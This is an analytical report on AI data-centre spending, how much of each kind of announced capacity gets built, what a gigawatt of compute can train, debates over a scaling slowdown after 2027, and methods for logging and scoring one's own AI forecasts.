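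The record of underestimates is short, and all of it comes from one boom. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the combined capital expenditure of the four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or find other investors. Oracle is already in this position, having spent $28.5 billion in its most recent reported quarter, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, with a negative free cash flow of $5 billion. If lenders became less willing to lend, spending could fall short of guidance for the first time in this boom. Epoch AI's August study of Anthropic's plans concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but it covered only that company.

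### How much to discount each kind of announcement

How to adjust a new announcement depends on which stage it has reached and whether an earlier total already includes it. Applying Rystad Energy's rates of 26% and 66% to OpenAI's 10-gigawatt lease would give between 2.6 and 6.6 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The campus should do better than the average plan for 2029 or 2030 because it has a tenant, but its size is unprecedented. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. If 10 gigawatts refers to total power, the campus would have about 7 gigawatts of IT power, which the largest site wouldn't reach until around the end of 2028 even if that trend continued.

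The discounts in the next table are rough, especially those for preliminary agreements, whose failure rate no one has measured. They apply to a typical project and should be smaller for one that has secured power, financing or a customer.

| Type of announcement | What it commits | Record so far | Supported adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for grid power, or capacity "in development" | Usually some land or an application | Texas requests are over five times the grid's record demand | Treat as an upper limit and don't add it to a forecast |
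| Letter of intent or preliminary lease | The parties to further talks | TensorWave's lease lapsed within months | Wait for a contract, and check for overlap with earlier deals |
| Multi-year plan for 2029 or 2030 | Often only the first phase | Stargate has about 12% running after 22 months; Rystad Energy expects 26% of such plans by 2030 | Count about a quarter, or more if it has a customer and power |
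| Project due within about two years | Usually a site, and often a lease | Rystad Energy expects 66% by 2030; some Stargate sites are 8 to 24 months behind early dates | Count about two-thirds and add a year |
| Building under construction | Much of the cost of the building | Sightline found 26% of projects late in 2025; two Abilene buildings were two to six months late | Count the full size and allow for a delay of up to six months |
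| Building finished but not confirmed as running | The building itself | Epoch AI counted two Abilene buildings too early | Allow up to six months for installation and testing |
| A hyperscaler's spending guidance for the year | The company's own money, though it can change the plan | Companies raised and met it in 2025; 2026 isn't complete | Don't discount the dollars, but don't assume the capacity will be on time |

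## What more spending does to AI capability

Spending more on data centres makes AI more capable, but companies have to spend far more every year just to maintain the recent rate of progress. Anyone who expected that rate to continue was already assuming spending on about the scale of Stargate. It is also hard to predict how much capability a given sum will buy, because companies use most of their chips for things other than training new models, and they improve their methods as well as their hardware.

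### From dollars to chips

A gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of this, and the building, land and utilities for the other $12 billion. The total includes construction labour but not running costs such as electricity. A gigawatt of total facility power costs less, about $30 billion, because not all of it reaches the servers. Epoch AI applies the same cost per gigawatt to every site, so a particular data centre could cost considerably more or less.

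A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Epoch AI assumes that IT power is 1.14 times server power, so this is $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, almost the same as the newer estimate. The lower figure in the newer estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that data centres have become cheaper.

The amount of computing a gigawatt can support depends on how efficient the chips are. For most of the planned Stargate sites, Epoch AI expects about 2.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of total power. Abilene will have only about 1 million on 1.2 gigawatts, or 0.83 million per gigawatt, because it uses Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, while the later sites should get more efficient ones. OpenAI's whole fleet was similar to Abilene at the end of 2025, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents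 on 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2.1 million figure is therefore a forecast that depends on chips continuing to improve. If it is right, a gigawatt that opens in 2028 will do about two and a half times as much computing as one at Abilene for roughly the same money, since the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed.

### What one gigawatt could train

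An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations (such as additions and multiplications) a second, using numbers stored in 16 bits. Chips spend part of any training run waiting for data or for one another, so suppose they achieve 40% of their maximum speed. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. One gigawatt would then provide:

2.1 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 7 × 10²⁷ operations

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, and Epoch AI describes it as the largest known training run. These are outside estimates, because companies rarely publish the actual figures. If they are roughly right, one gigawatt of data center capacity could train a model with about 350 times as much compute as GPT-4, or 15 times as much as Grok 4.

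The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a fifteenfold increase over Grok 4 takes about 20 months, so the trend would reach 7 × 10²⁷ operations around March 2027. The next table shows how this estimate changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Operations from one gigawatt | Compared with Grok 4 | Years of growth at the old rate |
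|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 × 10²⁷ | 15 times | 1.7 |
| Chips as efficient as Abilene's | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 times | 1.1 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 4 × 10²⁷ | 7 times | 1.2 |
| 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 29 times | 2.1 |

The last row may use the most realistic number format, since Epoch AI thinks most leading companies now train with 8-bit numbers. But in every row, a gigawatt provides only one or two years of growth.

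The same is true of Stargate as a whole. Epoch AI expects its seven American sites to hold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, as much AI computing power as existed in the world at the end of 2025. If OpenAI stopped serving customers and used all of it for one 100-day training run, the run would use about 7 × 10²⁸ operations on the original assumptions. The trend would reach that level in the summer of 2028. With 8-bit numbers, the total would double, and the trend would reach it at the start of 2029. Most of the sites are due to be finished in late 2028, so even this extreme use of Stargate would only keep training runs growing at about the old rate.

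Much of the new building is therefore needed to keep progress going at the old rate. Someone who already expected that rate shouldn't expect faster progress when they hear about the building, but they should become less confident that the rate will continue if companies stop building.

The compute used in training runs may already be growing more slowly. In a conversation about AI in 2040, Epoch AI staff said that Grok 4 was Grok 3 with additional training, which probably took less compute than training Grok 3 had. One of them took this as a reason to think growth might be slowing.

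### What companies do with their chips

AI companies use only some of their chips to train their next models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and inference (running finished models for users). It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute that year, about 60% of its total, and $2.7 billion on inference.

Most research compute doesn't go into training the released models either. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. They found that the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. These are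 shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of computing operations would be higher.

The two figures for OpenAI together give a more realistic estimate of what a new gigawatt adds. If half of the site's compute goes to research and a tenth of that half goes to final training runs, those runs get 5% of the total, equivalent to using the whole site for 18 days a year. One gigawatt would then contribute about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year to released models, less than a fifth of the figure for the 100-day run. This yearly contribution is about two and a half times the compute used to train Grok 4, or seven months of growth at the old rate. A company can concentrate its training at one site only if it has other sites from which to serve users.

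Companies use these experiments to find better training methods, and a company that skipped them would probably get less from its largest runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that Grok 4 learned from more data than any other model, yet reviewers didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

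Serving users may take an even larger share of compute in future. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 1 June 2026. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a Second Thoughts blog post, attributes the compute shortage to agents, which can work for hours on one request. Rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips had been falling but rose sharply, and Anthropic and others began to limit use. A data centre that opens during a shortage may mostly serve existing models, which would increase revenue and the use of AI but wouldn't directly improve the next model.

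### What a larger training run adds

Model performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Going from one gigawatt to two should therefore help about as much as going from five to ten.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this is a poor return. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. This corresponds to:

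error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

By this formula, five times as much compute cuts the error by about 8%. A training run with 350 times the compute of GPT-4 would cut the error by 25% if the method stayed the same.

However, a small reduction in error can matter a great deal. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity scores, which measure how well they predict text before any further training. Lower is better. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who says the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the score reached about 0.76. The model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with a Microsoft model that scored 0.819 on the same test, which is only about 7% higher. thezvi doubts that the score alone explains the jump, since many other things were improving at the same time.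 Even so, nobody seems able to predict which abilities will appear at which score.

Returns to compute also look better when measured by time horizon than by many benchmarks. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained in nearly the same way, so they differ mainly in compute. Each time compute grew by a given factor, the time horizon also grew by a roughly constant factor, whereas on many benchmarks the same increase only adds a number of points. The relationship held over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of these horizons from benchmark scores and don't consider the evidence decisive.

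OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much ten times the compute should help, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected, though many people had found it disappointing.

The gap between the United States and China also suggests that a lead in compute brings only a modest lead in capability. According to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, and its models are about seven months ahead. If models improved only because compute grew fivefold a year, a tenfold advantage would put them about 17 months ahead. But Chinese companies can shorten the lead by learning from American models, and the gap is larger in practice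 than benchmarks show, according to Second Thoughts.

### Better methods

Companies also learn to get the same performance from less compute, which is usually called algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of its pace. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or 2.8-fold progress a year. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from falling prices.

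The small differences between these figures compound. Over five years, halving every eight months gives a 180-fold improvement, while fourfold a year gives about 1,000-fold. The estimates also measure different things. Epoch AI's concerns the cost of training a model, while Gundlach and colleagues work from the price of using one. Second Thoughts estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, which would be 100,000-fold over five years. It is also uncertain whether each year's gains can be multiplied together, because a technique that helps today's models may not help models that are much larger.

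With algorithms improving threefold a year and training compute growing fivefold, effective compute (compute multiplied by how efficiently companies use it) grows about 15-fold a year. These rates show roughly how much an unexpected amount of compute should change a forecast. If a company trains its next model with twice the compute you expected, it is about five months ahead on the compute trend but only about three months ahead on effective compute. If a project delivers half the compute its backers promised, the company is behind by the same amounts.

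GPT-5 shows how far better methods can substitute for a larger training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a model from earlier the same year, because the company was concentrating on post-training. In this stage, which follows pre-training, developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. But OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

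A lot of recent post-training has used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord estimated that companies could increase the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the compute for pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Because reinforcement learning works only on tasks with checkable answers, he thinks benchmark scores are a poorer guide to a model's other abilities than they used to be.

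Reinforcement learning also gets less out of each chip. Denain and Wu assume that it uses at most 20% of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training on the chips they studied. Much of the work is generating trial answers, the same job as serving users, and newer chips are especially good at it. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that in the year to mid-2026 the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while its peak computing speed grew only 2.6 times. H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI bases on peak speed, would therefore understate the growth that matters for agents and perhaps for reinforcement learning. In one test with a real model, however, the newest chips reached only about half the speed Epoch AI had calculated. Epoch AI also expects a smaller gain from Nvidia's next generation, about 2.2 times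 per chip, after a gain of eight times from the last one.

A company can also get better answers by letting a model work for longer, which costs more per answer. Ord thinks time horizons may keep rising partly because companies spend more on each task, which a test that ignores cost won't show.

Pre-training became important again in 2026. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexity scores, even though they span almost three years. The scores then improve a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Ord suspects that the pattern is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. If the pattern is real, capability rose a lot during years when pre-training hardly improved, and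 a forecaster who followed only the size of training runs would have missed those gains.

### From a building site to a released model

The Abilene data centre shows how long it can take to get from construction to a better model. Construction began around June 2024, and Epoch AI judged from satellite images that the first two of eight buildings were probably running by September 2025. On 29 April 2026, OpenAI said it had trained its latest model, GPT-5.5, there. So the first model came about 22 months after construction began and, by Epoch's estimate, about seven months after the first chips were running.

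That was 15 months after the Stargate announcement, and it was that soon only because Crusoe had started building earlier. The newer sites will take much longer. The first building in Shackelford County should start operating in August 2027. If OpenAI again needs seven months, the first model trained there will come out around March 2028, more than three years after the announcement. The sites that Stargate added therefore can't explain any of the progress in AI during 2025 and 2026.

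It is also unclear how much the new hardware improved GPT-5.5. Each building at Abilene holds 50,000 Blackwell chips, so two of them could have done about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, nearly twice the total used to train Grok 4. OpenAI didn't say how much of that capacity it used, or whether all the training took place there. On log-perplexity, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which came out more than a year earlier. OpenAI may have used the new site to make a model of similar quality that was cheaper to run, or put most of the extra compute into post-training.

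### If spending stops multiplying

Training compute can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* offers a best guess that each further tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between starting a project and releasing a product. Investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will also want to see returns before they pay for the next increase.

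Some easier ways to increase compute are also running out. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but this may end around 2027 because a run that takes too long falls behind one that starts later with better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, fivefold annual growth would fall to about threefold. The leading AI companies could also use a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* implies that five of them used roughly 35% to 50% at the end of 2025. Taking all the rest would at most triple their compute, which is about eight months of growth at the old rate.

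Vladimir Nesov, who had read Stargate as a sign of slower growth, argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, when companies can no longer multiply their budgets and depend mainly on cheaper chips. It would then take 20 to 25 years to repeat the scaling of the roughly six years that began with ChatGPT. He expects new training text to run out at about the same time. He also sees signs that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities a model already has from pre-training. Pachocki's account of the mathematics results is consistent with this, since he credits a better pre-trained model.

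Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", though he doesn't predict a halt. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he suggests that scaling may become about half as important as it has been.

One reply is that better algorithms and cheaper chips would be enough to sustain progress on their own. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 each year and hardware by 1.4, so it would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years if spending stayed at a constant share of the economy. This is a good argument that progress wouldn't stop. But at 15-fold a year, effective compute grows tenfold in about ten months, so the argument still implies a slowdown of about half, which is close to what Ord expects.

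The reply also assumes that algorithms would improve as fast as before, which Whitfill and colleagues dispute. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and experiments need compute. In their model:

growth of time horizon = k × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = r × growth of experimental compute

Here k is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. The value of r is higher if experiments lead to more discoveries, and lower if good ideas quickly become harder to find. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, the equations combine to give:

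growth of time horizon = k × (1 + r) × g

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and the time horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth slowed to 2.2-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the doubling time would rise to 14 months.

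Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They projected that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. At 80% success, the delay was seven years. But their starting point already looks too low. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A month of work is about 167 hours, so the horizon would have to double about 3.8 times. AI would reach one month by spring 2028 if each doubling took seven months, and by spring 2027 if each took four. If AI gets there before compute growth slows, the slowdown will mainly delay harder milestones.

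### Whether AI can replace the lost growth

The main argument against a lasting slowdown is that AI will do more of the research. According to Second Thoughts, the easy supplies of chips and data may run out over the next few years, but AI could make up for this by designing better chips, producing training data and speeding up researchers' work. There is some evidence that this has begun. METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the use of AI in research, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers get 3.1 days of machine work for every day they work.

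However, a day of machine work isn't necessarily worth a day of research. The speed-up also came while these companies were acquiring much more compute. OpenAI, for example, has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Nobody has yet seen AI-assisted research sustain this pace while compute grows slowly.

The disagreement depends largely on whether research is short of labour or of experiments. The main model of Whitfill and colleagues assumes that only experiments matter, so it rules out by assumption the possibility that AI researchers could replace the lost growth. In an appendix, they add labour:

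growth of algorithmic efficiency = r × [(1 − a) × growth of experimental compute + a × growth of research labour]

If a is zero, adding AI researchers makes no difference. If it is one half and compute growth halves, algorithms can still improve at the old rate as long as research labour grows 50% faster. That seems achievable if AI can do the research, since companies can run many copies of a model. But the copies need chips too, and training runs would still grow more slowly. Extra researchers also may not substitute for experiments as smoothly as this formula assumes.

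The two views lead to different expectations for the end of the decade.

| What to look at | If slower spending slows progress | If AI-assisted research replaces the lost growth |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 | May slow too, but with less effect |
| Algorithms | Improve more slowly as experimental compute slows | Improve at least threefold a year |
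| One-month time horizon at 50% success | Around 2033, or earlier if AI gets there before spending slows | By 2029, and probably sooner |
| AI research | Speeds up, but has to wait for experiments | Accelerates sharply, between mid-2028 and mid-2030 according to the AI Futures Project |

These expectations will be testable by 2030 only if spending growth slows before then. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute and investment can keep growing exponentially until that year, although a change in investors' mood, tight regulation or a shortage of chips or electricity could prevent it. If they keep growing, fast progress in 2029 won't show that Ord and Nesov were wrong about what happens when spending growth slows. The most informative test would be whether progress in capability also slowed during a year or two of much slower growth in compute.

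## How to check your own expectations against what happens

You can test your expectations about AI within a year by writing down 10 to 20 numerical forecasts, leaving them unchanged, and scoring them when the results come in. A year of results can reveal a large error, such as medians that are too low on nearly everything, but it can't show that you are well calibrated. The forecasts also need rules for what to do if a measure is changed or dropped, because researchers corrected, replaced or abandoned several popular measures in 2026.

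### Writing the log

The indicators should come from several parts of the AI industry, because people who forecast benchmark scores well can still be far off on revenue.

| Group | Possible indicators | Where to find the result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best ECI score; best scores on a few tests that are far from their ceilings | Epoch AI |
| Time horizons | Longest 50% and 80% horizons published so far | METR |
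| Revenue and use | Run rates of the main AI companies; share of Americans naming technology as the top problem | Company statements, news reports, Gallup |
| Infrastructure | Hyperscalers' capital expenditure; gigawatts running at named sites | Company accounts, Epoch AI |

You can forecast each indicator by writing down a 10%, a 50% and a 90% value, along with the date on which you will check the outcome and the source you will use. The 50% value is your median. The other two form an 80% range, with a 10% chance that the outcome will be below it and a 10% chance that it will be above.

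The exact wording of a forecasting question matters. METR doesn't test every model, and in May 2026 its page had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. "The longest horizon METR has published by 31 December" is therefore clearer than "the horizon of the best model". When Cotra reviewed her forecast of $17 billion for AI companies' revenue in 2025, she found that she had misread the question. She had forecast revenue for the whole year, which did turn out close to $17 billion, but the question was about the run rate in December, which was about $30 billion.

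You also need a rule for what to do if a benchmark's owner corrects or withdraws it. You could drop the question, switch to the corrected version, or use the last score before the change. Any of these is reasonable if you choose it at the start, before you know which questions you got wrong and are tempted to drop them.

The log should stay unedited once it's complete. If you change your mind in June, you can add a new line with June's date and keep the old one. If you edit old entries instead, by December you'll be scoring forecasts you made when you already knew most of the answers.

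Cotra's public forecasts for 2026, the AI Digest survey and the AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* are good models. Cotra, for example, gave $110 billion as her median for the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. But she gave only a median, 169, for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so her median was too low, but without a range we can't tell whether the result should have surprised her.

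A dated spreadsheet is enough for a private log. Metaculus and Manifold let people record forecasts publicly, and Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows how to put a set of AI questions on such a site. The AI Digest survey publishes a leaderboard, which can help people see where they went wrong. According to the AI Futures Project, two of its staff finished 16th and 41st out of 413 in 2025, and both did worst on RE-Bench, where progress was slower than they had expected.

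It helps to write a second set of forecasts on the same day using a simple rule, such as continuing last year's trend. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament did not beat rules like this, so your forecasts may not either.

### Scoring three values

The easiest check is to count how many outcomes fell inside your 80% ranges. But this ignores how wide the ranges were and how badly you missed. The pinball loss takes both into account. For a value with probability q, it is:

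q × (outcome − value), if the outcome is above the value

(1 − q) × (value − outcome), if the outcome is below it

Lower is better. Suppose someone forecast METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of March 2026, with values of 3, 4.5 and 8 hours. The outcome was 12 hours, so the losses are:

10% value: 0.1 × (12 − 3) = 0.9

50% value: 0.5 × (12 − 4.5) = 3.75

90% value: 0.9 × (12 − 8) = 3.6

Average loss = 8.25 / 3 = 2.75 hours

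The 90% value was closest to the outcome but received almost as large a penalty as the median, because the penalty is heavy when a 90% value is too low. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) explains that the penalties are set so that stating the true value for each probability gives the lowest expected loss. For example, raising your 90% value by an hour reduces the penalty by 0.9 if the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.1 if the outcome is lower. On average, these effects cancel out when the chance of a higher outcome is exactly 10%, which is what a 90% value means.

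The loss also discourages people from giving very wide ranges to be safe. For an 80% range, the losses on the two outer values add up to a tenth of the range's width, plus the distance from the range to the outcome if the outcome falls outside it. In the example, that is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. The loss would have been only 1.3 for a range from 3 to 16 hours but 9.9 for a range from 1 to 100 hours, although both ranges contain the outcome.

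Each loss is in the units of its question, so you can't add a loss in hours to one in dollars. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting systems, handles this by comparing forecasters only within each question. In a personal log, you can count how often your loss was lower than the simple rule's. For quantities that grow by multiples, such as time horizons and revenue, it is usually better to take logarithms before scoring, because otherwise the loss will mostly reflect the largest numbers.

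Even if you use pinball loss, you still need to count how many outcomes fall inside your ranges. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021), a paper on electricity forecasts, notes that the score gives more weight to values near the median and is noisy for the outer ones, so calibration needs a separate check.

### How little twenty questions can show

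A calibrated person who writes 20 independent 80% ranges should expect 16 of them to contain the outcome. About 9% of the time, 13 or fewer will, and that person could wrongly conclude that their ranges are too narrow. The opposite mistake, failing to notice ranges that are too narrow, is more likely. Someone whose "80%" ranges contain only 60% of outcomes will still get 14 or more hits a quarter of the time, and could easily conclude that nothing is wrong. A calibrated person gets 11 or fewer hits only 1% of the time, so after a score that low it is fairly safe to make the ranges wider.

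All these figures assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI aren't, because one much better model can affect most of the outcomes at once. A standard approximation for how many independent questions a set is worth is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between a hit on one and a hit on another. Suppose r is 0.2. This means that missing one question raises the chance of missing another from 20% to 36%, which seems plausible for AI benchmarks. The effective number is then:

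20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 4

Twenty such questions test calibration about as well as four independent ones, so getting only 12 hits would be unremarkable. Adding ten more benchmarks to the log would hardly help, since by the formula 30 questions are equivalent to only 4.4 independent ones. You would learn more by including questions about electricity, public opinion or construction, and by keeping the log for several years.

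Dependence matters less for finding the cause of an error. If all your benchmark medians were too low and your construction medians were about right, you can raise the benchmark medians and keep the construction ones, even though you don't yet know by how much to raise them.

### Checking whether you change your mind too much

The lines you add during the year allow a different test, which doesn't require anyone to know what the right forecast was. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a belief moves with how much more certain the person becomes. They define:

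movement = the sum of the squared changes in a probability

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to zero when someone is sure either way. For a person who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When a probability changes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1) × (p − p′). A Bayesian's p′ equals p on average, so this difference averages zero.

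Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The first coin lands each way half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

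Now suppose Leila gives rapid AI progress by 2030 a 50% chance. Each time a company announces a huge data centre she goes up to 70%, and a few weeks later she is back at 50%. After five announcements, her beliefs have changed ten times by 20 points:

Movement: 10 × 0.2² = 0.40

Fall in uncertainty: 0.25 − 0.25 = 0

She has changed her mind a lot and is no more certain than when she started. If she had learned the answer, her uncertainty would have fallen by only 0.25, so she has already moved more than a Bayesian would expect to over the whole life of the question. Someone who went from 50% to 70%, then 85%, then 95% would have a movement of only 0.07 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.20.

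Leila's five announcements don't prove that she over-reacts, because a Bayesian will sometimes get a run of contradictory evidence. Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69. Their simulations suggest that the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. Each of Leila's round trips adds 0.08, so she would need 17 of them to pass even the lower figure. Combining several beliefs is more practical. Augenblick and Rabin recommend averaging over many changes and relying on the result only when the total movement is at least 3.

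They tried the test on 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Almost two-thirds of the forecasters revised their beliefs too much, and those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Random errors in the stated probabilities could explain this only if they were implausibly large. The volunteers were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved only about 5% too much during sports matches, and about 1% too much once the researchers removed very small trades.

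The test can find faults that a calibration check misses. For example, if a forecaster forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence, her probabilities can match the frequencies perfectly, but her beliefs will swing back and forth without becoming more certain. But the test is poor at catching someone who starts with the wrong belief and then updates it correctly, so a forecaster needs both checks.

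The test also doesn't work on a changing median date for AGI. A probability can only be between 0 and 1, so some amounts of movement are clearly too large, but dates have no such limit. Someone whose median goes from 2032 to 2045 and back might be responding correctly to evidence about a very uncertain date. To use the test, they would have to record their probability of AGI by a fixed year instead.

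### Revising a trend without abandoning it

After a few fast results, it is tempting either to dismiss them as noise or to assume that the new rate will last. A weighted average is usually better. Suppose you expected time horizons to keep doubling every seven months, which is 1.71 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5. You then observe a rate of 3.0 doublings a year, or one every four months, with a standard error of 0.7. Each figure gets a weight of one divided by its squared uncertainty:

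Old trend: 1 / 0.5² = 4.0

New data: 1 / 0.7² ≈ 2.0

The new data therefore get about 34% of the total weight:

1.71 + 0.34 × (3.0 − 1.71) ≈ 2.15 doublings a year

That is a doubling time of 5.6 months, a third of the way from the old rate to the new one in doublings a year. The uncertainty falls to about 0.41 doublings a year, so the 80% range for the doubling time is 4.5 to 7.4 months. If another year of data gave 3.0 again, the estimate would rise to about 2.4 doublings a year, or one every five months. Repeated evidence can therefore move your estimate most of the way to the new rate, but one burst of results shouldn't.

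The answer depends on the two uncertainties, which are partly a matter of judgement. Someone who thinks reasoning models changed the pace for good has less reason to trust the older data. If they doubled the standard deviation on the old trend to 1.0, the same calculation would give a doubling time of 4.7 months. The two rates should also come from different AI models. METR (2026) calculated its seven-month trend from models released between 2019 and 2025, so comparing it with the trend since 2024 counts some of the same results twice.

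How to forecast after a fast period also depends on why it was fast. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimated early in 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. But it predicted a return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then take up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. A weighted average estimates a single underlying rate, so if you expect the rate itself to change, separate forecasts for each year are better.

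Part of the acceleration may also come from the scale used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's tables, the best horizon went from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which covers most of the easy stretch. If Fithian is right, the growth rate from those years exaggerates how quickly models were improving.

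### When the measure changes

A forecast can miss because the measure changed rather than because AI did. On 3 March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. After the correction, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes. Excluding METR's public tasks reduced it to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had scored highly on a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

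Better results on easy tasks can also lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task. The recalculation also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, so people who track only one of the two horizons could draw the wrong conclusion.

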